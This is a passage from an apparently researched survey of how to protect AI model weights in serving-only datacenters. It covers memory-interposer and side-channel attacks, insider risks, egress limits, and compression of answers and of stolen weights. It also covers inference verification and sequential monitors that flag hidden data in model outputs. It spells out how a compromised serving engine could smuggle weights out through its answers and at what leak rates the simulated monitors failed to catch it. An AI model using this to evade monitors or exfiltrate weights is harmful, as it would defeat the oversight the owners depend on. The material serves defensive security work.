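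A later attack changes what the processor reads. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer from $159 worth of parts and used it to drop chosen writes to memory. The interposer causes an error on the line that carries commands to the memory module, so the module discards the write, and then blocks the error report. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first such attack to alter data on current DDR5 memory at full speed.

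On Intel machines, De Meulemeester and colleagues used DDRop to switch another virtual machine into debug mode and copy its memory. They also gave a malicious virtual machine the attestation record of a trusted one. Intel's stronger, optional protection mode would stop an attacker from tampering with someone else's virtual machine, but not from forging the attestation record of their own. The attacker needs one brief visit to the machine and control of the host's software, and can do the rest remotely.

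In the most worrying use of these attacks, the thief never has to visit the datacenter. They can buy a server with the same kind of processor, extract its attestation key and send the key server a valid-looking statement to request the weights. A serving-only datacenter has a simple defense because its owner knows exactly which machines it has. The key server can keep a list of their processors' serial numbers, refuse every other processor and accept connections only from inside the building. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists. Sakurai's system does much the same with certificates and adds about five milliseconds to each check. It works even if the attacker has stolen another machine's attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the machine it came from.

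This doesn't help against someone who can open one of the listed servers, and Sakurai leaves that case to the organization that owns the machines. Fixing the host's software makes the attack harder, since both TEE.fail and DDRop need control of it. A GPU's main memory usually sits in the same package as the chip, with no slot for an interposer, so the weights are most exposed while they pass through the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one option in which the accelerator decrypts the weights itself, so the host handles only encrypted data. The interposer could still forge the host's attestation, but the key server could require one from the accelerator instead.

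### Power, radio and voltage

A chip's power use and radio emissions change slightly with the numbers it processes. In an attack called BarraCUDA, researchers held a probe close to the chip on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras, and recovered the weights of neural networks from the recorded emissions. A datacenter GPU would be a much harder target because it runs far more calculations at once and has a heavy cooling plate over the chip. But restricting a machine to serving offers no protection against this kind of attack. It may even make the measurements cleaner, because a serving-only machine repeats the same calculation with the same weights billions of times, which gives an attacker plenty of measurements to average.

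Distance and shielding help. A probe has to be very close to the chip, so the attacker needs roughly the same access as someone installing an interposer. The enclosures, filters and jammers in MIRI's survey also work against signals that travel farther.

An attacker can take some power measurements without a probe. Shen and Qin mention attacks in which the host's power readings and performance counters revealed cryptographic keys from AMD's protected virtual machines. AMD has since added protection for the counters. A serving-only machine runs no program that could read them for an attacker, and one power reading per minute, sent out through a diode, is much too infrequent to track individual calculations.

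An attacker can also use the power supply to interfere with a chip. In a 2021 attack that Shen and Qin describe, researchers sent commands to the circuit that sets the processor's voltage. A brief, well-timed voltage disturbance made AMD's security processor skip the signature check on its firmware, which let the researchers load a malicious version and extract the processor's secret keys. The attack worked on three generations of processors, but it requires opening the server. It directly threatens a serving-only design because it breaks the rule that only signed code may run. The standard threat model for confidential computing excludes such attacks.

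### Tampered components

An attacker can also tamper with a server before it arrives. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that one could plant an interposer or swap in a modified memory module during shipping. In BadRAM, an attack that requires only a tiny change, researchers modified the chip in which a memory module stores its own description, so that the module reported twice its real capacity. Two addresses then led to the same physical memory, and the researchers could use one to access data that the processor protected at the other. AMD has added countermeasures for some attacks of this kind.

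Shen and Qin point out that someone in the supply chain could also use the flaw in Milan's permanent startup code to hide a program in the firmware of a server that otherwise starts normally. AMD advises owners to rewrite the flash memory with an official image. An owner could do this for every server on arrival, in a workshop with no connection to the datacenter.

A serving-only design lets the owner leave devices out of each server, so there are fewer places to hide something and fewer parts to inspect. The owner can also order machines with memory chips soldered to the board, which removes the slot that an interposer fits into, though a defective memory chip then means replacing the whole board. Since all the servers are identical, a technician can photograph or X-ray each one and look for differences. None of these measures detects a change inside a chip, such as an extra circuit that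 a manufacturer added under government pressure.

Chipmakers have started to protect some products against physical attacks. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon. Attackers often probe chips from behind because layers of wiring cover the front. The protection could make it harder to read out a fixed-function gateway, but it would not stop an interposer outside the chip.

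### Insiders

Most of the attacks above are easiest for someone who works in the building. Five repairs a day add up to roughly 1,800 visits a year, and an interposer takes minutes to install. The Ritual engineer argues that such an attack is still "loud", because someone has to bring equipment past guards and cameras, attach it to a working system and come back with the data. DDRop weakens this argument somewhat, because its board is small and the attacker doesn't have to return to collect anything if the data can leave over the network. In a serving-only datacenter, the data would have to get past the gateway.

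The owner can reduce the risk by having technicians work in pairs and swap whole servers instead of opening them. If anyone opened a server in place, a switch under the lid would cut the power, and the GPUs' memory would lose the weights almost at once. An employee other than the technicians would have to add the replacement server's processor to the key server's list before the replacement could load anything.

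Some cloud companies design their systems to limit what insiders can do. Amazon built its Nitro System so that its own operators can't access customers' data, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an outside company has checked this. The Ritual engineer objects that Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so it wouldn't stop an Amazon employee with physical access. Memory encryption is aimed at the few people who can touch the machine, and Nitro still restricts the thousands who could otherwise log in remotely.

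A serving-only design takes away most employees' access, so an attacker will concentrate on the people who approve updates, manage the key server or handle the hardware. No one should hold two of these jobs, because someone who both approves updates and handles the hardware could approve and install a malicious program without anyone else's help.

A government can order the datacenter's operator to give it access and keep quiet, so it doesn't need to bribe anyone. The Ritual engineer writes that in 2023 the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which are secret demands for records. The engineer also speculates that a government could force Intel or AMD to hand over the keys that attestation relies on. An AI company may accept that risk from its own government, but it would have to consider it carefully before putting its weights in a datacenter abroad.

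## What can leave through the model's answers

Even if the owner closes every other route, the datacenter still has to send out answers. An attacker who has taken over the serving engine could send out pieces of the weights in those answers. The gateway's format checks can't prevent this, but the owner can limit how much data leaves and check whether the answers came from the model.

### How long a theft must take

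Model weights are much larger than most secrets, so a cap on outgoing data, known as an egress limit, slows down their theft. The minimum time is

time ≥ compressed size of the weights ÷ outgoing data per day that the attacker can use

This bound holds for any method of hiding data if the cap covers every way out, including the timing and header channels that a gateway has to suppress.

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post that accompanies a research paper, considers a one-terabyte (TB) model and a company that sends out 1 TB of text a day. An attacker who controlled all of that text would need one day to send out the weights. The post bases its traffic figure on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. The post contains an arithmetic error: a trillion tokens at two bytes each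 take up 2 TB, not 500 gigabytes (GB), so its assumptions give about 4 TB a day for OpenAI. A commenter used Google's traffic to estimate that each datacenter sends out 1–10 TB of answers a day, and put the size of a frontier model at 1–10 TB as well. One day therefore still seems a fair starting point for a single site.

The same theft can be measured in tokens. If a vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, one token can carry at most log₂(200,000) ≈ 17.6 bits. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so the thief needs at least

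8 × 10¹² ÷ 17.6 ≈ 455 billion tokens

One online estimate of 57 billion tokens is too low by a factor of eight because it doesn't convert bytes to bits. At $25 per million tokens, a thief who had to buy all 455 billion through ordinary accounts would pay about $11 million, slightly more than the budget RAND assumes for a standard operation by a leading cyber power.

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued that an upload limit might prevent theft of the weights, not only delay it. According to the scaling rules of the time, a company gets the most capable model for its money by training on about 20 tokens per weight. If it expects the model to generate vastly more tokens than it was trained on, the company should probably have spent more on training a better one. The total number of tokens a company's best model generates might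 therefore be close to the number of its weights.

Suppose a model's weights take up 10¹⁴ bytes, and the model generates 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens before the company replaces it. If compression shrinks each token to 0.1 bits, which was Greenblatt's optimistic guess, all the answers together come to

8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1 bits = 8 × 10¹³ bits = 10¹³ bytes

An attacker who controlled every answer for the model's entire life would get only a tenth of the weights.

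Recent traffic is less favorable to this argument. A 1 TB model that sends out 1 TB of text a day for four months produces 120 times its size, which is still twelve times its size after tenfold compression. Greenblatt had warned that the argument works less well for models that companies train to be cheap to run, because they generate many more tokens per weight. He gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance of being at least a useful line of defense.

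In practice, an egress limit mostly gives the owner time to notice a theft. Anthropic adopted one in May 2025, along with more than 100 other security measures, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company's systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest that someone is copying the weights. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time. To set them, it had to find out where its data was going, which also helped it detect other problems. The full report describes the limits as experimental and says the security standard does not have to withstand attacks by nation-states.

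The limit on outgoing traffic has to be higher than the average, or customers will lose service at busy times. An attacker can use the spare capacity between the average and the limit without displacing any real answers. Using all the capacity would be faster, but every customer's requests would fail, and the company would notice quickly. The owner can reduce the spare capacity with a limiter that allows short bursts but enforces a strict daily total. The limit also has to cover the whole site, because an attacker who controls many servers could copy a different part of the weights from each.

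Enforcing the limit is comparatively simple. The compression post estimates that a limiter needs fewer than 200 lines of code, which would make it very well suited to formal proof. Redwood Research also suggests choosing a cable that physically can't carry more data than the site needs and having several independent devices count the outgoing data.

Egress limits do little to protect small secrets. If a company serves a public model with a private 100 MB adapter and allows 1 GB of answers a day, someone could copy the adapter in 2.4 hours. A 256-bit key that decrypts a model's weights fits into 15 tokens, so a thief who already has the encrypted file needs almost no bandwidth to steal the key. The owner should keep encrypted copies behind the same egress limit as the weights, and keep the key out of the serving engine's reach, as Anthropic's trusted loader does.

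### Compressing the answers

The owner can set a tighter limit on outgoing data if real answers take up less space. Greenblatt proposed running a weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected area. The strong model writes the answer inside, and the weaker model helps compress it.

The compression relies on arithmetic coding, which uses short codes for likely text and long codes for surprising text. If the weak model gives the next token probability p, that token takes about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one at 99% takes about 0.014 bits. The computer outside runs the same weak model, so it makes the same predictions and can turn the code back into text. It already has the prompt, so the prompt never has to leave the protected area.

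*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on real conversations with chatbots. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the weak model, the answers shrank to 18% of their original size. The team then trained adapters for ten topics, such as programming and role-play. The answers shrank to 9% with the right adapter, and to 10% when a program picked the adapter from the prompt alone. This still leaves more than one bit per token, over ten times Greenblatt's optimistic guess.

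An answer can shrink further if the customer doesn't need the exact wording. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus rewrite its solutions to competition math problems as briefly as possible and then compressed them, which brought them down to 3.9%. Such rewriting may suit a calculation better than an explanation for a student, and the team didn't measure clarity or teaching value.

The paper's most extreme compression method resembles the game Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku, a smaller model than Claude Opus, drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its draft. The protected side can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same questions, so only Opus's ten answers, at one bit each, have to leave. A typical Opus answer to a competition problem has about 18,000 bits.

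With these ten bits, Haiku solved some of the problems that Opus could solve and it couldn't, 23–72% of them on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. But Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so most of this improvement didn't come from Opus. On a programming test, Haiku recovered 36.4% of these problems alone and 37.9% with Opus. Opus could also see the correct solution while answering, which it couldn't in normal service. The post about the paper says the method isn't ready for production.

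All these methods require both copies of the weak model to produce identical results, because a tiny rounding difference can make the rest of an answer undecodable. Identical results are easier to get in a datacenter with fixed software and uniform hardware, but the outside computers must have the same software and hardware.

The company can also reduce how much text leaves the datacenter. If the model writes several answers and picks the best, the others can stay inside. Its intermediate reasoning can stay inside too, since customers often don't need to see it. Redwood Research also suggests giving researchers computers next to the datacenter, so that the large amounts of text they generate never cross the limited link.

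### Compressing the stolen weights

Companies compress models to make them run faster, and the compressed version has to work immediately. A thief can also compress a model, but can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how small a model can become under these looser conditions.

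Researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenth of the usual 16 bits. They then repaired the compressed model by training it on a billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the original training data. It scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6%, no better than guessing, so the compressed weights had preserved most of what the model knew.

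A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might compress to 0.1 bits per weight. They based this only on how closely the compressed weights match the originals and didn't test whether such a model still works. Nobody has shown how far a thief could compress a frontier model.

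The table applies both kinds of compression to a 1 TB model whose answers take up 1 TB a day uncompressed. The last column assumes the model has a trillion eight-bit weights and that the thief can shrink them to 1.15 bits each.

| How the answers leave | Size of answers | Time to copy the weights | Time with compressed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 100% | 1 day | 3.5 hours |
| Compressed with a general weak model | 18% | 5.6 days | 19 hours |
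| With an adapter for the topic | 10% | 10 days | 1.4 days |
| Rewritten briefly, then compressed | 3.9% | 26 days | 3.7 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06–0.4% | 250–1,700 days | 36–240 days |

These times assume that the attacker controls everything that leaves. Brown and colleagues also consider an attacker who can use only a small part of the text. In their example, a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights leaks at most 600 megabytes a day. At that rate, copying the model takes 6,000 days uncompressed, or 188 days if the attacker compresses it 32-fold. If the company has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day, compression raises the attacker's chance of finishing undetected from 0.25% to 83%.

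This example is pessimistic in two ways. A 32-fold reduction leaves half a bit per weight, and the smaller Qwen model had already lost eight percentage points at 0.58 bits. The example also assumes that the chance of detection stays the same however much the thief takes, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

The type of answer matters even more. If each user in this example also received one image a day, about 50 times as much data would leave, and the thief could copy even the uncompressed model in four months. A company that offers images, speech or video should therefore generate them on machines that don't hold the language model's weights, so that the strict limit can apply to text alone.

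Brown and colleagues tried three defenses that change the weights themselves. One, extra training, made a model harder to compress, but only by 3–10%. Another regularly rearranges the weights without changing what the model computes, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. They found that a thief could easily undo the rearrangement for a single layer, although recovering the whole model looked much harder.

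The most promising of the three was a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when the company installed that copy. It took a tenth of a second to compute, and the team could still read it without errors after further training. They didn't test whether someone could remove it on purpose. After a theft, which a mark can't prevent, the owner can read it to find out which datacenter to investigate.

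### Replaying answers

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) introduces a form of inference verification, a way to check whether an answer is the one the model should have given. This is possible even though a language model picks its tokens partly at random, because a computer calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers.

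vLLM, for instance, uses the seed to calculate a random number gᵢ for each token i in the vocabulary. It adds this to the token's score zᵢ, divided by the temperature T, and picks the token with the largest total:

zᵢ / T + gᵢ

If the random numbers follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, each token wins with exactly the probability that the model gave it. Anyone who has the weights, the prompt and the seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same token. Verification works as follows:

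1. A trusted log records every request, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks some of the answers at random.
3. It runs each prompt and its answer through a trusted copy of the model.
4. It works out which token the seed should have produced at each position and flags answers that differ too much.

The verification server already has the whole answer, so it can check all the tokens in one pass instead of generating them one by one. This uses the hardware roughly three to five times as efficiently as generating an answer.

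Even honest servers sometimes produce a different token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a GPU may add in a different order when more customers are using it. If two tokens have almost the same total, rounding can change which one the server picks. In the experiments, this could happen for about 2% of tokens.

The verifier therefore has to accept more than one token at some positions. If it accepts n tokens at a position, an attacker can convey at most log₂ n bits there, which is nothing for one token and one bit for two. The sum over all positions is an upper limit on what an attacker can send without being flagged, however they hide the data. If 2% of positions allowed two tokens and the rest only one, an answer could carry at most 0.02 bits per token on average, about 1/900 of the maximum of 17.6.

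Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 3 to 30 billion weights. They used 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the theoretical capacity remained, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. With 1,000 GB of traffic a day, copying a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of one. The paper gives this traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the calculation works only with gigabytes.

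The paper also gives two inconsistent false-alarm rates: 10⁻², or 1%, in its abstract and 10⁻²%, or 0.01%, in its list of contributions. If the rate is per token and errors are independent, about 5% of 500-token answers would contain a false alarm at the lower rate, and over 99% would at the higher one. At either rate, the owner can't treat a single flagged token as evidence of theft.

The server needs to check only a sample of messages. A company that sends 1 TB of text a day, at 2 kilobytes per message, sends 500 million messages a day. If 1% of them carry stolen data, replaying one message in 5,000 will find about 1,000 messages with stolen data each day.

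The guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot alter the log or the verification server, cannot predict which answers the server will check, and has no other way to get the weights out, such as through timing. The method also doesn't help if the model reveals its weights as part of its normal behavior, because the replay would produce the same answer. The tests didn't include speculative decoding, though a serving-only build could leave it out.

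The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, which the owner also has to protect. It never deals with customers directly, though, so it could receive the log through a data diode and send back only a pass or a fail. Running it on a different kind of chip would make it harder to compromise both systems with one attack, but different chips round differently, which would cause more mismatches.

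Other kinds of inference verification are less suitable. A cryptographic proof that the calculation was correct gives the strongest guarantee, but Rinberg and colleagues put the time required at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2. Comparing the model's internal activations is much faster, but it shows only that the model could have produced the text, not that the tokens were sampled honestly.

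Verifying and compressing answers both limit theft, but their effects don't multiply. Suppose compressing answers lets the owner cap traffic at 100 GB a day, while verification leaves room for 5 GB of hidden data. The thief can still take 5 GB a day without being flagged. At that rate, stealing 144 GB of compressed weights would take 29 days, compared with more than six months if the thief didn't compress them.

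The egress limit is still needed because verification usually happens after an answer has left. An attacker who doesn't care about getting caught could send as much as possible before anyone reacts. With a limit of 100 GB a day, they would get at most 25 GB out if it took six hours to stop them. The owner could also hold back each answer until it passes verification, but customers would wait longer, and the verification server would have to check every answer.

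### Combining evidence from many answers

Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how many suspicious tokens should raise an alarm. This is hard because a monitor that runs for years has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) proposes a test that limits the chance of ever raising one.

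The test works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, before each answer, that it will contain a suspicious mismatch. The amount of money represents the evidence against the server. After each answer, the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor chooses using only earlier answers. With q = 0.05 and λ = 10, for example, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 10.5, and any other answer halves it.

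If the server is honest, these bets are fair or unfavorable to the gambler. A theorem from probability then limits the chance of ever reaching 200 dollars to 1 in 200, no matter how long the gambler plays. The monitor raises the alarm at 200 dollars. There is up to another 0.5% chance that q is too low, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

This holds only if the server was honest when the owner estimated q and the model, hardware, software and mix of prompts have not changed since. A serving-only datacenter keeps most of these fixed between updates, but customers may start asking different kinds of questions at any time. The owner would have to estimate q again after each update and whenever the prompts change noticeably.

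The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the monitor will catch an attacker. In simulations with four models, the monitor detected every leak by an attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. An attacker who knew the seed and leaked more slowly was harder to catch. The monitor always detected such a leak at 0.026 bits per token through Qwen3-32B, usually within about 100 answers, but never detected one at 0.030 bits per token through Qwen3-30B-A3B within the test's 250 answers.

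At 500 billion tokens a day, a leak of 0.03 bits per token comes to about 1.9 GB a day. A thief would need 17 months to copy a terabyte at this rate, or 11 weeks to copy a version compressed to 144 GB. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that keeping leakage this low does nothing to protect small secrets.

For comparison, they used the 2025 paper's rule for dangerous tokens as an immediate alarm. It went off in nearly every honest series of 250 answers and missed every attacker who didn't know the seed. The 2025 paper didn't propose using the rule this way, but the result shows why the owner needs a sound method for combining evidence.

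A real monitor could be much more sensitive than the simulated one. The team had only 125 answers per model from which to estimate q, so they used a very cautious formula that gives a q of 5.6% even to a kind of mismatch that never occurred in those answers. With 12,500 answers, which a large company handles in seconds, that figure would fall below 0.06%. More data won't remove honest mismatches, though. In these tests, they were three to four times as common per token in the two models with a mixture-of-experts design, which many frontier models use.

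It also helps to keep the seed away from the serving engine. Another component could hold the seed and pick the tokens. That component would have to sit inside the protected area, close to the GPUs, because of the traffic that separate sampling creates, and the owner would have to trust it separately.

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built an inference verification prototype that runs on production inference and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began to sign all its internal token traffic, which exposed one very rare and harmless error. The owner can use signatures to detect changes made to tokens after the engine signs them, but a compromised engine could sign false tokens, so the owner also needs replay. Anthropic hasn't published the prototype's false-alarm rate or how much hidden data could still get past it.

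### Learning about a model by querying it

Neither egress limits nor verification stops someone from learning about a model through its honest answers. For very simple models, those answers can be enough to copy the weights. Brown and colleagues cite 2016 work that recovered the exact weights of a logistic classifier, which has one weight per input, from its answers alone.

An attacker can recover far less of a large language model from its answers. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of a language model through its public interface. That layer turns the model's last activations into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Because there are many more scores than activations, the scores follow a pattern that depends on the layer's weights, and an attacker who collects enough scores can recover the layer. In a model with 8,192 activations and a vocabulary of 128,000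 tokens, the final layer would have about a billion weights, or 0.1% of a trillion-weight model. The other layers are much harder to recover, as with Li's chip.

The simplest defense is to return the chosen tokens without their scores, as the minimal serving engine does. This also makes hidden messages harder to read. The simulated attackers in the October 2026 study used scores to decode their messages. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that Anthropic's interface doesn't provide scores. An attacker could still send hidden messages without them, but probably at a lower rate.

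Distillation uses the model's answers to train another model, not to recover the original weights. The new model has different weights and, according to Brown and colleagues, is usually much worse than the original, but it can still save a competitor a great deal of research. Anthropic reported distillation campaigns against its models in February 2026, seven months before the joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA.

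An egress limit can't prevent distillation, because the billions of tokens that the agencies described are a small amount of data. Ten billion tokens take up about 20 GB, or 2% of a day's answers for a company that sends out 1 TB a day. The answers used for distillation would also pass verification, because the model produced them.

The company therefore has to rely on account checks and monitoring outside the protected area, such as looking for groups of accounts that send similar questions. Keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the datacenter probably helps too, since an imitator can learn more from a full solution than from the final answer alone.

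## Complete designs, their costs and their critics

Each measure described so far protects one part of a datacenter. RAND, Apple and an industry task force have combined many of these measures into complete designs, and Anthropic has built a prototype of an isolated environment for its own work. Only Apple's design is in public use. All the designs limit machines to approved programs, as in reading (b), but they differ in how much code they approve, who can change it and what users have to give up.

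### RAND's secure inference datacenter

RAND's August 2026 design is the closest to a serving-only datacenter, because the facility exists to run trained models. Its engineers would design it for that purpose, down to individual circuits. It would combine data diodes, verified protocols between separate zones, and fixed, minimal software.

On paper, this meets (b) for the whole facility. The diodes even meet (c), since a one-way optical link can't compute anything. The remaining code is the serving software, whatever the other zones need, and presumably the accelerators' firmware. Few people and little data can enter the building, so only a small staff could change any of this code.

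Limited connections, restricted physical access and fixed software make the facility inconvenient. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for ordinary commercial service.

RAND argues that engineers could build such a facility today from proven technologies. But it urges interested organizations to start detailed design and prototyping, so a lot of engineering remains. Data diodes, verified kernels and shielded rooms have worked elsewhere. Accelerators that can protect weights from their own host are less mature, so RAND's claim is more convincing for the facility's boundary than for the machines inside it.

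The claim conflicts less than it first appears with RAND's 2024 conclusion that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A site that only runs finished models avoids training and research, which require far more people and programs to have access to the weights.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Some requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs are too demanding for the model on the device. Since 2024, Apple has sent them to a service whose servers have no remote login, even for Apple's engineers during an outage. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company limits what these servers can run.

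The original servers use Apple's own chips and a reduced operating system made from parts of iOS and macOS. For each server, Apple signs a list of all the code that may run on it. A security processor called the Secure Enclave loads this list, and nobody can add to it while the server is running. The server also can't compile new code, so an engine that compiles its kernels at startup, as vLLM can, would not work on it.

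Apple left debugging tools and general-purpose logging out of the servers. They can send out only certain measurements, in a format Apple has fixed and reviewed in advance. The programs that control inference are written in Swift, a memory-safe language, and the first stage of reading a request has separate memory.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute meets (b) in a working public service. It is the best evidence that operators can run many AI servers without logging in to them. The approved code still includes an operating system and a complete inference program, and Apple can change all of it by signing a new release. Apple can't easily do so in secret, because a user's device won't send data to a server unless attestation shows that the server's software is in a public log, and Apple publishes that software within 90 days.

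Apple built the service to protect users' data, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat as a separate goal from protecting the model. Removing remote login, debugging and general logging helps with both goals, as do Apple's hardware checks. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. It checks each server again after delivery to the datacenter, and an outside observer monitors the process.

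Other protections don't carry over to weights. Apple's servers delete a request after answering it, but the weights must stay in memory as long as the model is in service. Apple also hides who sent each request and encrypts it so that only a few servers can read it. Someone who breaks into one server therefore gets a small share of the requests and can't choose whose. One break-in can be enough to steal all the weights, because every server or group of servers that runs the model holds a complete copy.

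The public log also works differently for weights. Users' devices check Apple's software independently, but an AI company would both sign the software and own the weights, so it would have to create an independent check internally. For example, the staff who run the key server could refuse to release a key to any software missing from a log that the whole security team can read.

### Flaws in Apple's service

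Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) judged Apple's design far better than many others when Apple announced it. Researchers have since found several places where the service was weaker than the design.

One of them found a way to change a server's behavior without adding a program, and received $150,000 from Apple, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* explains how the attack worked:

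1. The first program to start on each server downloads and unpacks other software, with full control of the system.
2. It didn't properly check the file names in an archive, so a specially written name could place a file outside the intended folder.
3. The researcher built an archive with a valid software package, so that the server would start normally, and an extra configuration file.
4. The configuration file switched on a logging program that was already on the server, and made it send its records to the researcher's computer.

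The records included request identifiers, token counts and response times. The researcher tested the attack only on the simulated server that Apple provides for such work. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) gives the flaw a medium severity of 6.5 out of 10 and lists the release that fixed it.

Attestation didn't detect the change, because it covered the approved software but not the writable files that configure it. A serving-only machine should therefore keep its settings in read-only memory or include them in its attestation. The attack also depended on a logging program that the server didn't normally need. As with vLLM's optional loaders, Apple would have been safer leaving the program out than including it switched off.

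In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested the service by altering the tokens that a Mac sends to prove it is allowed access. Each request includes a long-lived token for the device and a one-time token. Apple's servers accepted the same one-time token between two and five times, and accepted a long-lived token after the researchers had replaced its signature with zeros.

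Apple's published source code contains a check of that signature, but the live service apparently didn't run it. Outsiders couldn't have learned this from the source code, and they can't confirm that the code matches the program on the servers because Apple's builds aren't reproducible. These flaws don't expose any weights, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token, but they show why a serving-only datacenter needs reproducible builds too.

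Dittmar and colleagues also built a chatbot on top of the service by switching off security features on their own Mac. Apple offers the service only for particular tasks, such as summarizing an email. Customers control the software on their own devices, so a datacenter's gateway has to enforce every limit itself.

### Apple's move to NVIDIA hardware

In 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's datacenters for its most demanding features, such as agents that use tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still has to approve all the software.

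The trusted computing base, the code that has to behave correctly, is much larger on these servers. Apple doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to keep out the host's software, so it counts everything from the firmware to the host's operating system. To limit the risk, it keeps a permanent record of every machine in the service. For the most sensitive components, it also requires attestation from at least two chips by independent makers. Someone who stole an Intel attestation key, as in TEE.fail, would presumably have to defeat another company's chip as well. A separate virtual machine that receives no outside input holds the keys.

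Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview. If they work as described, an AI company could restrict NVIDIA servers in much the same way without designing its own chips. But even though Apple designs its own chips and operating systems, it accepted a great deal of other companies' code to run its largest models. An ordinary AI company would probably have to accept at least as much.

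### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers all of an AI company's most sensitive work, including training and research. The machines that hold the weights sit in "weight enclaves", isolated areas within a larger network that has no connection to the outside.

Only tested and signed code may run inside an enclave, including the programs for individual operations on the accelerators. Nobody may write and run code there interactively. Research experiments that AI models write and run must take place outside the enclaves, on confined machines without direct access to the weights.

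The enclaves meet (b), but they aren't limited to serving, because the approved code can include programs for training, fine-tuning and studying a model's internals. Each of these programs could introduce flaws. A company could reduce the risk by serving models from a separate enclave with a much shorter list of approved programs.

The people who test and sign code control what runs. Commands that affect the weights need two people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted class of staff.

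The greatest drawback is that a company couldn't sell access to a model from the protected network, because the public can't reach any component in it. Thiergart and colleagues expect that the models in most need of this protection will be worth more for automating the company's own research than for selling answers. A site that sold access would have to add a strict gateway and accept the risks that outside requests bring.

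Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave. The draft doesn't yet set the limit. According to the draft, the method works only if the model is much larger than the output the company needs. To reduce that output, the strong model could write only the plan for an experiment, and a weaker model outside the enclave could carry it out.

Anything too large for the limit has to leave on encrypted drives. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, but it hardly affects serving, because each site needs new weights only when the company releases a new model.

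According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the host processor's protected area to isolate their memory and check their code, whereas SL5 requires the accelerator to do this itself. The draft also says that current accelerators don't prevent composition attacks, in which a compromised host combines permitted operations to extract the weights. The single-layer command that makes Li's hard-wired chip vulnerable is an extreme case of this attack.

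The accelerator could accept only approved sequences of operations, as ASCEND-CC does, or the owner could merge many small operations into a few large kernels and verify those. Both methods should be easier to apply to serving than to research, since a fixed model repeats nearly the same operations for every token. New hardware features take years to develop, so the draft urges companies to approach chipmakers early.

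The building requirements come from US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The protected area has radio shielding and interlocking doors, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone. Only the most thoroughly vetted employees may enter unescorted, and only in groups of two or more. They must accompany every visiting technician.

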